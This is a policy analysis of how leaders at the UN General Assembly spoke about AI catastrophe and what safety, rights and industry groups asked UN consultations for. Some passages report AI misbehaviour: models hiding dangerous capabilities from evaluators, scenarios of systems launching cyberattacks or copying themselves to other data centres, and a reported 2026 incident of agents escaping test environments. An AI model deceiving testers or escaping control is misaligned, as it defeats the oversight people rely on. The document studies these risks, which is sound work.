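| United Kingdom | "The danger of losing control of the machines themselves" | Loss of control |
| United States | People must govern the technology, not have it "govern us" | Grave danger |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | AI is among the existential threats that the world neglects | Grave danger |
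| Monaco | AI is an existential threat, with unprecedented risks for peace | Grave danger |
| Somalia | AI poses "new and terrifying threats" | Grave danger |
| Iceland | AI could become "a tool of destruction" | Grave danger |
| Singapore | AI weapons raise the risk of nuclear escalation | Grave danger |
| Nicaragua | In malevolent hands, new technologies are weapons of mass destruction | Grave danger |
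| Italy | Machines could replace the human intellect and devastate the job market | Present harm |
| Chile | Schoolboys made fake pornographic images of a girl | Present harm |
| Ethiopia | AI should be used responsibly, for humanity's benefit | No risk |
| Malta | Leaders should not fear AI | No risk |

By the strict definition, two of about 39 speeches in 2023, or 5 per cent, warned of AI catastrophe. Including every warning of grave danger raises the total to at least nine, or 23 per cent. The broader count is closer to what people usually mean by catastrophe because it also covers misuse and war, but the narrower one matters more to anyone who wants the UN to deal with AI that people cannot stop.

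Benjamin Netanyahu gave the clearest warning apart from Dowden's. He listed the disruption of democracy, lost jobs, crime, hacking and AI-driven wars, then said that an even greater threat, once "the stuff of science fiction", might lie behind these. He wanted the leading nations to deal with the dangers quickly and together, but he proposed no treaty or UN body. He spent longer on the benefits he imagined, from boundless clean energy to robots caring for the elderly. He also expected Israel to be one of the handful of nations leading AI development.

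Joe Biden's speech is the hardest to classify. His promise that people would govern AI, "not the other way around", could refer to machines taking power, or it could be a figure of speech about a technology that changes society faster than governments can respond. He wanted AI systems to be safe before companies released them, and he promised to protect citizens from AI's "most profound risk", but he did not say what that risk was. A more generous reader could count his speech as an explicit warning, which would raise the total from two to three.

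Giorgia Meloni also spoke of machines taking over from people, but she meant at work. She argued that earlier machines had replaced physical labour and left people free for intellectual tasks, whereas AI might replace the intellect too. She feared that more and more people would become unnecessary and that wealth would be concentrated among a few. These harms could be severe, but they could come from systems that did exactly what their owners wanted.

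In 2023, the governments that wanted a new international AI organisation were different from those that warned of losing control. South Korea and the Holy See supported such an organisation, and Spain offered to host its headquarters. South Korea talked about rules on digital ethics, and the Holy See about algorithms deciding people's futures. The explicit warnings came from Israel and the United Kingdom, neither of which asked for an organisation. Counting the two groups together would overstate the support for a UN body to prevent loss of control.

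### Did the warnings become more common after 2023?

The best-known speeches of 2024 used strong language about AI, but none was as explicit as Netanyahu's remark. Guterres described two "existential threats", the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI. His examples were the power of a few companies, the manipulation of people, and a "Great Fracture" that would split the world into two internets and two economies. Just Security discussed this speech under a heading about existential threats, but most of the other remarks it cited there were about elections and disinformation.

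Biden was more specific than he had been the year before, warning of risks "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons", as the analyst Javier Surasky recorded. This is a clear warning of possible catastrophe caused by people who misuse AI, so it belongs in the grave danger category.

Chile's Gabriel Boric asked the Assembly to remember a law from Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot may not harm humanity. Some readers would count this as a warning about control, because it suggests machines that act by themselves. But Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* reported that Chile's practical complaint was that AI often perpetuates existing biases, and that it called for traceable algorithms and data audits. It is therefore safer to put this speech in the grave danger category also.

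Before the 2025 debate, Surasky (2025) predicted it would focus on how to govern AI, AI's environmental footprint, and the growing gap between countries with advanced digital industries and those without. He did not include loss of control among these issues. After the debate, CADE's *UN General Assembly highlights threats of unregulated technology* identified inequality, social manipulation and autonomous weapons as the risks speakers had raised.

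Two speeches in 2025 came closer to warning of catastrophe. Volodymyr Zelensky, referring to drones and AI, spoke of "the most destructive arms race in human history". Guterres said that technology "must be our servant not our master", according to the United Nations' coverage of the session. Both belong in the "grave danger" category, because Zelensky was describing weapons that armies use against each other and Guterres's phrase is ambiguous in the same way as Biden's in 2023.

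By September 2026, leaders had a real incident to discuss. In July, according to the Center on International Cooperation, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Guterres named "runaway AI" as an existential threat just before the session. Andy Burnham told the Assembly that governments must heed the warnings.

Leaders outside the main AI powers mostly spoke about things other than catastrophe. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes ten of them from the general debate, and none of the quotations mentions losing control of AI. Türkiye's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI, Barbados wanted every state to have the chance to shape the rules, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The full speeches may contain stronger warnings, so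 these short quotations are evidence of what the two writers found distinctive, not of how often leaders mentioned catastrophe.

Two of the ten argued against caution. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", though he accepted that people could use AI to wage war. Argentina's Javier Milei objected to giving governments the power to limit what others could create, and promised not to regulate in advance. A count of speeches that mention AI would include both, as it did Malta's in 2023.

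The UN's report on Rahman's speech summarizing the 2026 debate listed "control" among the questions that delegations had raised, along with accountability and fair access. The remark he highlighted was that "no machine possesses democratic legitimacy". That is an argument about who has the right to make decisions, and a government could agree with it and still believe that engineers will always be able to switch a machine off.

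### What did the other speakers worry about?

Unequal access to technology was the most persistent concern. In 2023 Digital Watch counted 44 speeches on digital development, slightly more than the 39 on AI. Germany warned AI would deepen divisions if only richer countries could use it, and Indonesia called access to safe AI crucial for developing countries' growth. The next year Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised a "true oligopoly of knowledge", and Malawi's Lazarus Chakwera said AI was giving some nations unfair advantages.

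The argument was much the same in 2026. Bangladesh's prime minister did not want today's digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa connected AI to the minerals they export, such as Congolese cobalt, and South Africa wanted more of the processing and technological development to happen in Africa. For these governments, the more likely danger is having too little AI. Slowing down the most advanced models would not address that danger, and could make it worse if it preserved the current gap between countries.

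A wider range of countries, rich and poor, worried about disinformation. Mia Mottley of Barbados said in 2023 that democracy could not survive if people did not share the same facts. Greece's Kyriakos Mitsotakis warned in 2024 that AI could become a "weapon of control", meaning that some people could use it to control others. In 2025 a speaker called AI "very dangerous" without safeguards, but gave children's mental health and disinformation as examples rather than catastrophe, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*.

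Speakers mentioned AI's effect on work less often. Meloni raised it, as did Argentina, which said in 2023 that robots and AI would force countries to rethink education and production and find ways to preserve work.

Autonomous weapons are the subject most easily confused with loss of control, because both debates use the phrase "human control". Digital Watch reported in 2025 that San Marino, for example, wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over life-or-death decisions in conflict. An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its commander intended and still kill without a person approving the attack. The objection in that case is that nobody made the final decision. A weapon could also escape its commander's control, but most speakers did not raise that possibility.

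Some governments asked for specific action on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023, Antigua and Barbuda supported a binding ban by 2026, and the Holy See wanted a moratorium while states negotiated. Ireland called for a treaty by the end of 2026 in its 2024 speech, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA79*.

### What can a count of speeches show?

Political scientists treat general debate speeches as useful evidence because governments choose the subjects themselves. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017) describes the debate as one of the few opportunities for smaller and less powerful states to make their positions known. A country that spends part of its speech on AI has less time for debt, borders or climate. The rise from five mentions to 128 therefore shows a change in what governments thought worth raising.

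Mentioning AI catastrophe in a speech does not show how much a government would do about it. A mention creates no duty, requires no money and does not oblige the government to vote for anything. Once most other leaders are talking about AI, a speechwriter has good reason to add a sentence about it so that the country does not look out of date.

The counts can also miss serious concern. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the Security Council that the world should prevent "risks beyond human control". Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked the General Assembly in 2024 for equal emphasis on development and security in AI and, in Surasky's account, named no such danger. China had not necessarily changed its mind, since the Council meeting was about AI and security, while Wang's speech had to cover all of Chinese foreign policy. Mozambique, which had warned the Council of a possible catastrophe, asked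 the 2025 Assembly for an active African role in setting standards, according to Digital Watch.

A total also gives every speaker the same weight. Monaco's warning counts as much as one from the United States, whose companies develop many of the most capable models. Equal weighting is reasonable for predicting a General Assembly vote, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will restrain an AI developer.

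A better count would need the full official text of every speech. UN staff translate the speeches of many leaders, who speak in their own languages, so a search for an English phrase depends partly on the translator. Machine transcripts, which were all Jahangir and Hendrix had for Milei, add errors. A better count would also need two people to sort the speeches separately and publish the sentences behind each decision, so that others could check the difficult ones. The two would probably disagree about Biden in 2023 and Boric in 2024. There are so few explicit warnings that one or two such disagreements could change the result by half.

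Recording what each speaker asked other governments to do would also help. In the 2023 debate, Costa Rica's foreign minister announced that Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico were preparing a resolution on autonomous weapons. Other delegations could negotiate its wording and vote on it. Netanyahu gave his warning three days into the same debate but proposed nothing comparable for them to vote on.

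## What did AI safety organisations ask the UN for in 2023 and 2024?

AI safety organisations mostly asked the UN to gather and share knowledge about AI, through an expert panel, a record of accidents and better tests of new models. They seldom asked it to restrict what companies could build. They also differed in how plainly they spoke of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute did not mention extinction in the joint principles it submitted for the Global Digital Compact in 2023. In 2024, a group made up mainly of Oxford philosophers urged the Advisory Body to treat the risk of extinction as seriously as nuclear war.

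### Who took part?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies, recruited 41 people from 25 organisations in March 2023 to advise on the Compact. They worked in three rounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023):

1. In a survey that ran from 1 to 10 March, participants proposed 93 principles and 63 commitments or actions. They also said what the UN should and should not do about AI.
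2. FLI sorted similar proposals into groups, and participants commented on them and voted them up or down online.
3. FLI presented the results in a one-hour call and asked for final comments.

FLI condensed the 93 principles into five: reducing risks throughout an AI system's life, transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity. These five are weak evidence of what the group as a whole thought most important, because participants had cast 253 votes, an average of fewer than three per original principle, and FLI's staff did the sorting and wrote the final wording.

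Safety organisations were a minority in this group. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance each sent one person. The AI company DeepMind and the OECD sent two each, and Chile's national AI centre sent seven. Participants could answer anonymously, and FLI did not name the author of each proposal, so readers usually can't tell which ideas came from people worried about catastrophe.

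Of the 34 participants who answered the question, 18 had not been aware of the Compact process before FLI approached them, and 18 did not plan to respond separately. FLI described the first group as a majority of "institutions", but only 25 institutions took part, so it must have been counting people. Some participants said they had no staff to follow UN consultations and could not tell whether a submission would affect the outcome.

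The Advisory Body's consultation attracted more organised interest. In *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, Wiaterek (2024) called the consultation a "unique opportunity" and urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to respond. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*, another post for the same readers, noted that the Simon Institute had also responded.

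Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dated its response 30 March 2024, one day before the announced deadline. The philosophers responded in April, after the organisers had apparently extended the deadline. The online form allowed 3,000 characters per section, or about 500 words, which favoured people who already knew what they wanted to change.

### What dangers did they describe?

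FLI's five principles deal with discrimination, unexplained decisions and unequal access, which are common concerns among organisations that work on responsible AI. They do not mention extinction or machines escaping human control. The longer proposals in the appendices are closer to the usual concerns of safety organisations. One participant pointed out that several companies had agreed on practices for releasing language models safely, but had no public agreement on safety during research. There was also no database of accidents inside laboratories. A rule that applies only on release would not cover harm that a model causes while its developers are still testing it.

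FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in the same month, but it did not include that request in the consultation results. It had promised to stay close to what participants submitted, and an organisation such as DeepMind was unlikely to endorse a pause. FLI also submitted a paper in its own name, *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI*, a later FLI page, lists the four issues raised there as risk identification and mitigation, technological partnership, shared benefit and prosperity, and loyalty. "Loyalty" presumably means that an AI system should serve the person who uses it and not the company that sells it.

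The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with diplomats in Geneva, gave a more technical account of the danger in *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*. The paper is about large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt to many uses. Engineers "grow" these models through training rather than designing them line by line. Adding computing power gives a model new capabilities, but nobody can predict which ones or fully explain how the model reaches its answers. Developers therefore have no reliable way to make it pursue human values. The Institute told the UN that, according to experts, continued scaling could undermine human control over critical infrastructure.

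It also argued that very different AI problems have similar causes and solutions. On this view, a biased hiring system and a model that tries to preserve itself are both dangerous because nobody can see how they work or hold their developers to account. Better tools for understanding models would help with both, so human rights groups and people worried about catastrophe could support the same measures.

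This is a good basis for a political alliance, and the Institute had spoken with human rights organisations in Geneva. But it is only partly right about the technology. An auditor can often find bias by comparing a system's decisions about different groups, without looking inside the model. That method would not expose a model that behaves well only during testing.

Apollo Research (2024) described this problem to the Advisory Body. The organisation specialises in whether AI systems can evade human control, for example by deceiving their users or designers. It treated deception as a capability that makes other dangers worse and harder to see. If a model can recognise a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen, and hide what it knows, the testers will wrongly conclude that it is safe. The model could hide its hacking skills in the same way.

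Saad (2024), writing for a group of philosophers in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, objected that the Advisory Body's interim report mentioned existential risk only indirectly, as something people were concerned about, and added that there was debate over whether to assess such threats at all. He asked the Body to state directly instead that many experts expect AI to pose an existential threat in the coming decades. The submission had 17 signatories, 12 of them from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, who signed as individuals and not on behalf of their institutions.

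To support the change, Saad wrote that leading laboratories, international leaders and relevant experts commonly accept that advanced AI "might" cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The claim is fair but modest, because even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree with it. Saad gave no probability and based his argument on how bad and how permanent the outcome would be.

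One private individual who answered the consultation also asked for AI to be recognised as a potential existential risk. The respondent warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, and wanted strict safety standards and limits on hazardous technologies. They deliberately left out other subjects and tried to raise points that larger organisations might have missed.

### A panel, a database and an observatory

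Participants in FLI's consultation thought the UN's main advantage was that every country belongs to it. They wanted it to bring governments together and produce information that anyone could use. They were sceptical of more principles, which companies could use to look responsible without changing anything. Some also doubted that states with conflicting interests could agree on rules that protected democracy and human rights.

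AI safety organisations' most important request was for an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. According to the Future of Life Institute, participants believed companies were withholding lessons about AI risks, or sharing them selectively, to protect their competitive advantage. A trusted panel could collect those lessons and publish an assessment that most experts accepted.

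They also wanted the UN to build a database of AI accidents, using the reports it already prepares on conditions in individual countries. Under one proposal, governments would measure the capabilities of the most advanced models, require developers to disclose audit results, and protect employees who reported large-scale risks. For military AI, participants suggested procedures to stop incidents from escalating and asked the UN to consider a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

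The Simon Institute also wanted shared reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers. Its main addition was a forum where organisations that audit AI systems could coordinate across countries. It said most auditors were then in the United States and the United Kingdom. It also proposed scholarships for experts from poorer countries. It thought the UN lacked technical expertise of its own, so it proposed specialists there who would forecast AI's capabilities and harms.

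The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance suggested modelling the auditing forum on one at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where nuclear regulators exchange experience. The IAEA forum is much weaker than the agency's better-known inspectorate, which inspects nuclear sites. Auditors could learn from each other, but they would still need a government or a company to let them examine a model. The Institute thought companies would agree because they were eager to prove their products trustworthy. This is plausible for a company that expects to pass an audit, but less so for one that has found a problem it would rather fix quietly.

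The Institute also praised Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" as a set of hard-coded rules, which is inaccurate. Anthropic writes down principles and trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using them. The model can still break a principle because training may not fully teach it, so the Institute's description makes the method sound more reliable than it is.

Apollo Research made the most detailed proposal, a UN AI Observatory with three jobs. The first was to improve the science of testing. Apollo distinguished between what a model can do, how likely it is to do it in different situations, and how closely its behaviour matches human intentions. It said the field was still young, and relying too heavily on current methods could lead companies to release unsafe systems. Researchers needed to establish whether a test measured the right property, rather than just a similar one, and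 whether it gave the same result when repeated.

Tests also go out of date after a model's release. A company might test a model without internet access and later connect it to the web, where it can do things the testers never saw it do. Apollo wanted researchers to study when such a change should require new tests. The Observatory could hold a yearly conference on these questions and help researchers find funding and computing power.

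The second job was to connect national bodies such as the British and Japanese AI safety institutes through a protected channel. Apollo thought it unlikely that every country would have good testing within five years. With this channel, a government without its own specialists could use other countries' findings, and companies would have fewer gaps between national rules to exploit. The Observatory might also provide a secretariat for the AI safety summits that had begun at Bletchley Park.

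The third was to collect reports of harms, accidents and near misses from companies and national databases. If a country had no database, the Observatory would take reports directly from companies and pass the relevant ones to that country's government. Apollo also suggested rewards for researchers who found dangerous flaws and, if states agreed, secure channels for whistleblowers. If an AI system had caused serious harm in one region, the Observatory could help other governments take it off the market quickly.

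Apollo rightly called the Observatory's remit "light-touch", since the Observatory could have warned a government about a model but could not have ordered the company to withdraw it. Apollo tests models, so it would gain from a UN body that promoted the field. Its admission that existing tests were unreliable is still a good argument for research, but it is also a reason not to make passing those tests the condition for releasing a powerful model.

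### Limits on AI development

Saad's group went further and asked governments to decide in advance how they would respond to dangerous developments. Saad proposed exercises in which officials would act out a crisis. In one scenario, a system would depart from its intended behaviour, start cyberattacks or copy itself to other data centres. In another, experts would discover that a model that anyone could already download could help people make biological weapons.

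Governments could also promise to act once AI systems crossed a threshold, either in their capabilities or in the computing power ("compute") used to build them. Possible responses included a coordinated pause in development, agreed limits on deployment, and strict international oversight of safety tests and supply chains. Saad wanted states to agree on their response in advance, because there might be no time to negotiate in an emergency. He was not asking for any of these measures immediately.

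Governments would also find it easier to accept a limit early, before they knew whose company would reach it first. But they would need to check whether a developer had crossed the threshold, and Saad did not explain how. A compute threshold is easier to check than a capability threshold, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. It is also a cruder measure of danger, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power.

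Saad also asked the Body to adopt the precautionary principle, using language from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting before the danger is proven, but it does not settle which measures are worth taking. Two governments could both accept it and still disagree about a pause, which, unlike a cheap accident database, could delay new medicines or leave poorer countries further behind.

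The individual respondent made the boldest proposals, including a global authority to monitor the supply of computing power, follow advances in algorithms and regulate access to both. High-risk uses of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would need a licence. Developers would have to build in an off switch that outsiders had checked, and each system would need a certificate showing that it was not merely pretending to share human aims. Apollo's response shows that this last requirement was premature, because the certificate would be only as reliable as the test used to issue it.

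The table compares the five sets of requests.

| Request | Future of Life Institute consultation | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, 2023 | Apollo Research | Saad | Individual respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Panel like the IPCC; impact assessments for risky systems | Forecasters at the UN | Tracking of emerging threats | Dedicated session on existential risk | Continuous monitoring of AI development |
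| Evaluations | Independent tests that the law requires | Audits by outside organisations | Research on testing; a network of national institutes | Tests for signs of consciousness; oversight of safety tests in an emergency | Regular audits; a certificate against deception |
| Incident reporting | UN accident database | Common standards for reporting | Global database, including near misses | Crisis exercises, but no database | Global system, including near misses |
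| Compute monitoring | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Thresholds that trigger agreed responses | Global oversight of supply |
| Licensing | Not requested | Not requested | A possible later use of incident data | Not requested | For high-risk AGI |
| New agency | Expert panel; an "IAEA for AI" only in a footnote | Forum for auditors | UN AI Observatory | Not requested | Global authority |

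All five wanted some form of risk assessment and evaluation but had different measures in mind. Four asked for incident reporting, and those requests were much more alike. Only the individual asked directly for licensing, and no organisation asked the UN for immediate power to stop a company from training a model. The footnote in FLI's results mentioned proposals for an IAEA for AI that could have enforcement authority over high-risk systems, but did not recommend one.

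### Where did they disagree?

They disagreed most sharply about sharing AI models. FLI's participants wanted access spread widely so that people everywhere could use AI to solve their own problems. Saad objected to the interim report's generally favourable view of openness and asked the Advisory Body to stop promoting open-source models. He was concerned about companies releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a company publishes them, it cannot take them back, and anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards or train the model to do something dangerous.

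Saad suggested that companies could offer safe services to everyone while keeping the weights private. This would give people many of the benefits that FLI's participants wanted, but the company would still set the price and terms, and could cut off a user or a country. A government worried about depending on foreign technology might therefore want the weights themselves.

The respondents also disagreed about whether a machine's interests could ever count. Saad said that some future AI systems might be conscious or able to suffer, and that governments should consider their welfare if there was a realistic chance of this. He cited a survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected the possibility of future conscious AI. That result is reason enough to investigate, though it does not show that most of the others expect conscious AI.

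Saad recognised that this could conflict with safety. Keeping a powerful AI system from harming people might require monitoring it constantly, and stopping one that launched cyberattacks might require deleting it. Either could wrong the system if it had moral standing. The individual respondent wanted every AGI system to have an off switch and did not raise this objection. Few delegations had probably thought about this question, and Saad gave it more space than he gave existential risk, which may have made the submission less persuasive to readers who were still deciding whether extinction was a serious concern.

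In 2023, the Simon Institute stressed what different AI risks have in common. By April 2024, it wanted negotiators to distinguish advanced AI from narrow systems built for one purpose, according to *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024), which summarised the Institute's response to the first draft of the Compact. It argued that this would let governments control the most dangerous systems without limiting access to ordinary ones. It also wanted governments to agree on "red lines", thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. Both requests brought the Institute closer to Saad's position than to that of FLI's participants.

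### What happened to the requests for the Compact?

The expert panel was the clearest success. According to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, the adopted Compact began the process of creating a UN scientific panel on AI, seeking a UN role in governing the technology, and funding AI skills and resources in developing countries. The Scientific Panel resembles the body FLI's participants requested, and the Global Dialogue fits their view that the UN should bring all governments together. The Simon Institute had asked for help for experts from poorer countries.

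States eventually created a weaker panel than the one in FLI's appendix. FLI's panel would have recommended solutions to the most important AI problems, whereas resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". About nine months after states adopted the Compact, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, warned that the Panel and the Dialogue might not deliver the promised transparent and effective approach based on human rights.

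The Compact did not adopt several other requests, including an accident database, a forum for auditors and red lines for advanced AI. Its AI commitments covered only non-military uses, so they could not include the proposed ban on machines launching nuclear weapons.

The Compact includes transparency and accountability, two of FLI's five principles, but this is poor evidence that FLI influenced it. In its survey, FLI pointed participants to a collection of 158 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations. Negotiators could have found the same two ideas in many of them.

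It is also hard to give FLI much credit for the panel. Climate science provided an obvious model, and many people outside the safety organisations had suggested something similar. The Secretary-General had already proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report. One participant in the consultation supported that proposal, and the Secretary-General appointed the body seven months after the consultation. FLI may have contributed earlier, since it helped develop ideas inside the UN as the civil society "champion" for AI in the work on the 2020 plan.

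Negotiators also understood harm differently. The UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* stated that "the misuse and missed use" of digital technologies harms everyone. A hospital that cannot afford a useful diagnostic system is an example of missed use. A diplomat who gave both problems equal weight could easily support a panel and more training, but might see red lines for the most advanced models as another way to keep useful technology from poorer countries.

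### Jaan Tallinn, Yi Zeng and the Advisory Body

Two of the Advisory Body's 39 members had clear ties to people working on catastrophic AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded FLI and is a major donor to AI safety research. Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in July 2023, studies the long-term risks of AI. Both had signed the statement on extinction risk that Dowden later quoted to the General Assembly.

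As members, the two could argue with colleagues, comment on drafts and object to wording before publication, which Apollo and Saad could not do. But they served in a personal capacity, so Tallinn did not represent FLI. The Body called its final report a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Two members could not have blocked a passage that the other 37 wanted, or added one that most of them opposed.

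Their influence on the text is therefore difficult to trace. One of them may have fought for the interim report's brief reference to existential risk, with the qualification about debate added to satisfy other members. The reference could equally have come from a colleague or the Body's staff, since the subject was in the news throughout 2023. Establishing which would require earlier drafts or accounts from people who were present.

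## What did other organisations tell the same consultations?

Many of the rights groups and businesses that wrote to the Advisory Body did not mention loss of control. They asked it to deal with surveillance, censorship and corporate power, or to avoid regulating too early. A few addressed loss of control directly. One human rights organisation wanted the UN to tackle present harms first. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejected the description of AI as an existential threat, but accepted that a system might briefly escape control.

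Silence about loss of control is poor evidence of opposition. The group may think the danger is imaginary, or it may have used the 3,000 characters the online form allowed to write about its own field. A group that ranks the danger below present harms has made a judgment about it, but new evidence could change that judgment.

Respondents also had little reason to dispute the risk of losing control of AI, because the interim report gave it little space. The UN AI Advisory Body called a comprehensive list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what might be harmed. Its list has 30 entries, including predictive policing, deepfakes and concentrated economic power, but none is about AI that people cannot control. Elsewhere the Body noted a disagreement over whether to focus on "present day or potential future harms" and did not take a side.

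### Rights groups

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, responded to both the 2023 call for papers and the interim report. Its *Submission to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* is mainly about AI systems that do roughly what their owners want. Authorities can use facial recognition to follow people's movements, and software can help identify a journalist's source. Social media companies use AI to remove posts, but the AI is bad at nuance and may delete legitimate speech. ARTICLE 19 wanted a ban on remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. It also wanted organisations to publish a human rights impact assessment before deploying other high-risk systems.

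In its second response, ARTICLE 19 complained that the Body treated speech mainly as a source of danger. The Body had listed only "nudging" as a risk to freedom of expression but referred to disinformation several times. ARTICLE 19 pointed out that disinformation has no internationally agreed definition and that governments have already restricted free speech in responding to it.

In response to the call for papers, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed a general method for judging AI systems. Its paper, *Global AI Governance* (Skoric and Wisniak, 2023), objected to frameworks that consider only business risks and outside threats such as security. ECNL wanted every decision about a system to start from a human rights impact assessment, with independent assessors and a forum that could demand changes. Governments would permanently ban systems that are inherently incompatible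 with human rights, pause those with severe effects, and regulate the rest before deployment.

Skoric and Wisniak did not mention loss of control, but their method could cover it. Two of their criteria are the severity of the harm and whether victims could obtain a remedy. A credible risk of extinction would score very badly, since nobody would be left to compensate. A third criterion, a causal link between the system and the harm, is harder to establish before the harm occurs. An assessor can trace a wrongly refused benefit to a particular program, but the evidence for loss of control comes largely from laboratory tests and forecasts.

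APC's position was closest to that of the safety organisations. Its feedback of May 2024 was mostly about women, marginalised communities and the power of large companies, and did not mention loss of control. But APC asked the Body to apply the precautionary principle, suggested licensing, and said that some risks are unacceptable and cannot just be mitigated. It also said that "risky development beyond a pre-defined threshold should be halted", but did not explain what the threshold would measure. This was firmer than Saad's proposal, which included a pause only as one of the responses governments might prepare.

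### Who gets to decide?

Connected by Data, a group that wants communities to benefit from data about them, was mainly interested in who governs AI. Davies (2024), in *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, said the group's response focused on the institutions needed to carry out the Advisory Body's first principle, that AI should be "governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". His summary does not mention loss of control.

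The philosophers in Saad's group wanted to change the same sentence. Saad proposed removing the word "by", because infants, future generations, animals and possibly some future AI systems cannot take part in government but may have interests that count. He kept the word "inclusively", so he was not trying to exclude the public. But a civic group could reasonably worry about the change, because a small group of experts can much more easily claim to govern for everyone's benefit than to include everyone in governing.

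The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2024) pointed out that large companies in richer countries often control the data, computing power and skilled staff, while poorer countries supply workers, who are often exploited, to moderate content and give feedback on AI systems.

### Should present harms come first?

AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, argued most clearly for starting with present harms in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024). It objected to speculation about benefits as well as dangers. The Body hoped that AI would help with climate change, but AlgorithmWatch replied that the world is failing on climate because it does not take the necessary measures, not because it lacks technology. It pointed out that employers already use AI to track workers, people use it to fabricate disinformation, and biased systems discriminate.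 AlgorithmWatch wanted these problems addressed before major work on "yet unknowable harms". Groups concerned with present harms did not always agree on which ones mattered most. ARTICLE 19, for example, was more worried about how governments respond to disinformation.

AlgorithmWatch also thought the interim report's talk of an existential threat was itself dangerous, because it distracted from real problems and could justify harming people now for a greater good later. It blamed "longtermist" thinking, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and said technology firms and investors were funding it.

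The objection about justifying present harm is serious for anyone who weighs billions of future lives against people alive today, but neither Saad nor Apollo Research asked the Body to accept present harms in exchange for future safety. The claim about distraction is a weak criticism of the interim report, which mentioned the existential threat in only part of one sentence in its description of risks. It may be a fairer criticism of press coverage or research funding. Some AI safety funding does come from technology, including from Jaan Tallinn, a member of the Body, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but does not make them false.

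Under the proposed order, some work might also never begin, because it would have to wait for governments to solve discrimination and exploitation, which have no end date. AlgorithmWatch quoted the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who wanted to start with the harms people "experience and will likely experience". On his view, a future harm counts now if it is likely enough, so the dispute is about probability. Saad suggested ranking harms differently, with the most caution for those that are extremely severe and hard to remedy, whenever they might occur.

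AlgorithmWatch nevertheless wanted stronger rules than most of the safety organisations did. It called the functions the Body proposed for international governance "shockingly under-ambitious", because six of the seven relied on observation, soft law or self-regulation. It accepted that a binding global treaty might not be feasible, but asked the Body to study existing binding laws and advise other countries on how to copy them. An effective national law of this kind could restrain a frontier developer more than Apollo's proposed UN Observatory could have.

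### Business

Business groups wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) said in a summary of its response that impact assessments should examine specific uses and large-scale deployments, not "the technology in the abstract". This makes sense for many systems, because the same language model might plan a holiday or recommend a dose of medicine, and a rule strict enough for medical advice would be unnecessarily strict for holiday planning.

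The approach works less well for a model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. If a model copied itself out of a company's laboratory during testing, there would be no customer and no deployment to assess. USCIB wanted developers as well as deployers to assess risks, which could help if developers' duties began during training. Its summary does not discuss loss of control.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies. Its *Submission to the United Nations Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence’s Interim Report* (2024) recommended voluntary commitments for most AI, with binding duties only for "tangible harms and well-established risks". CCIA argued that detailed rules would quickly go out of date and slow useful innovation. It also asked the Advisory Body to emphasise the "missed uses" that result from too much caution.

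CCIA did not mention loss of control, but its standard would make that risk difficult to regulate. Waiting for tangible harm is reasonable when people can recover from the first accident, but the first serious loss of control might be irreversible. CCIA's wording would still let governments act on a "well-established" risk, so its effect would depend largely on who decided when the evidence was good enough. The Body's proposed function on compliance left open the possibility of binding global rules. CCIA wanted the Body to delete it, and AlgorithmWatch had criticised it as underdeveloped.

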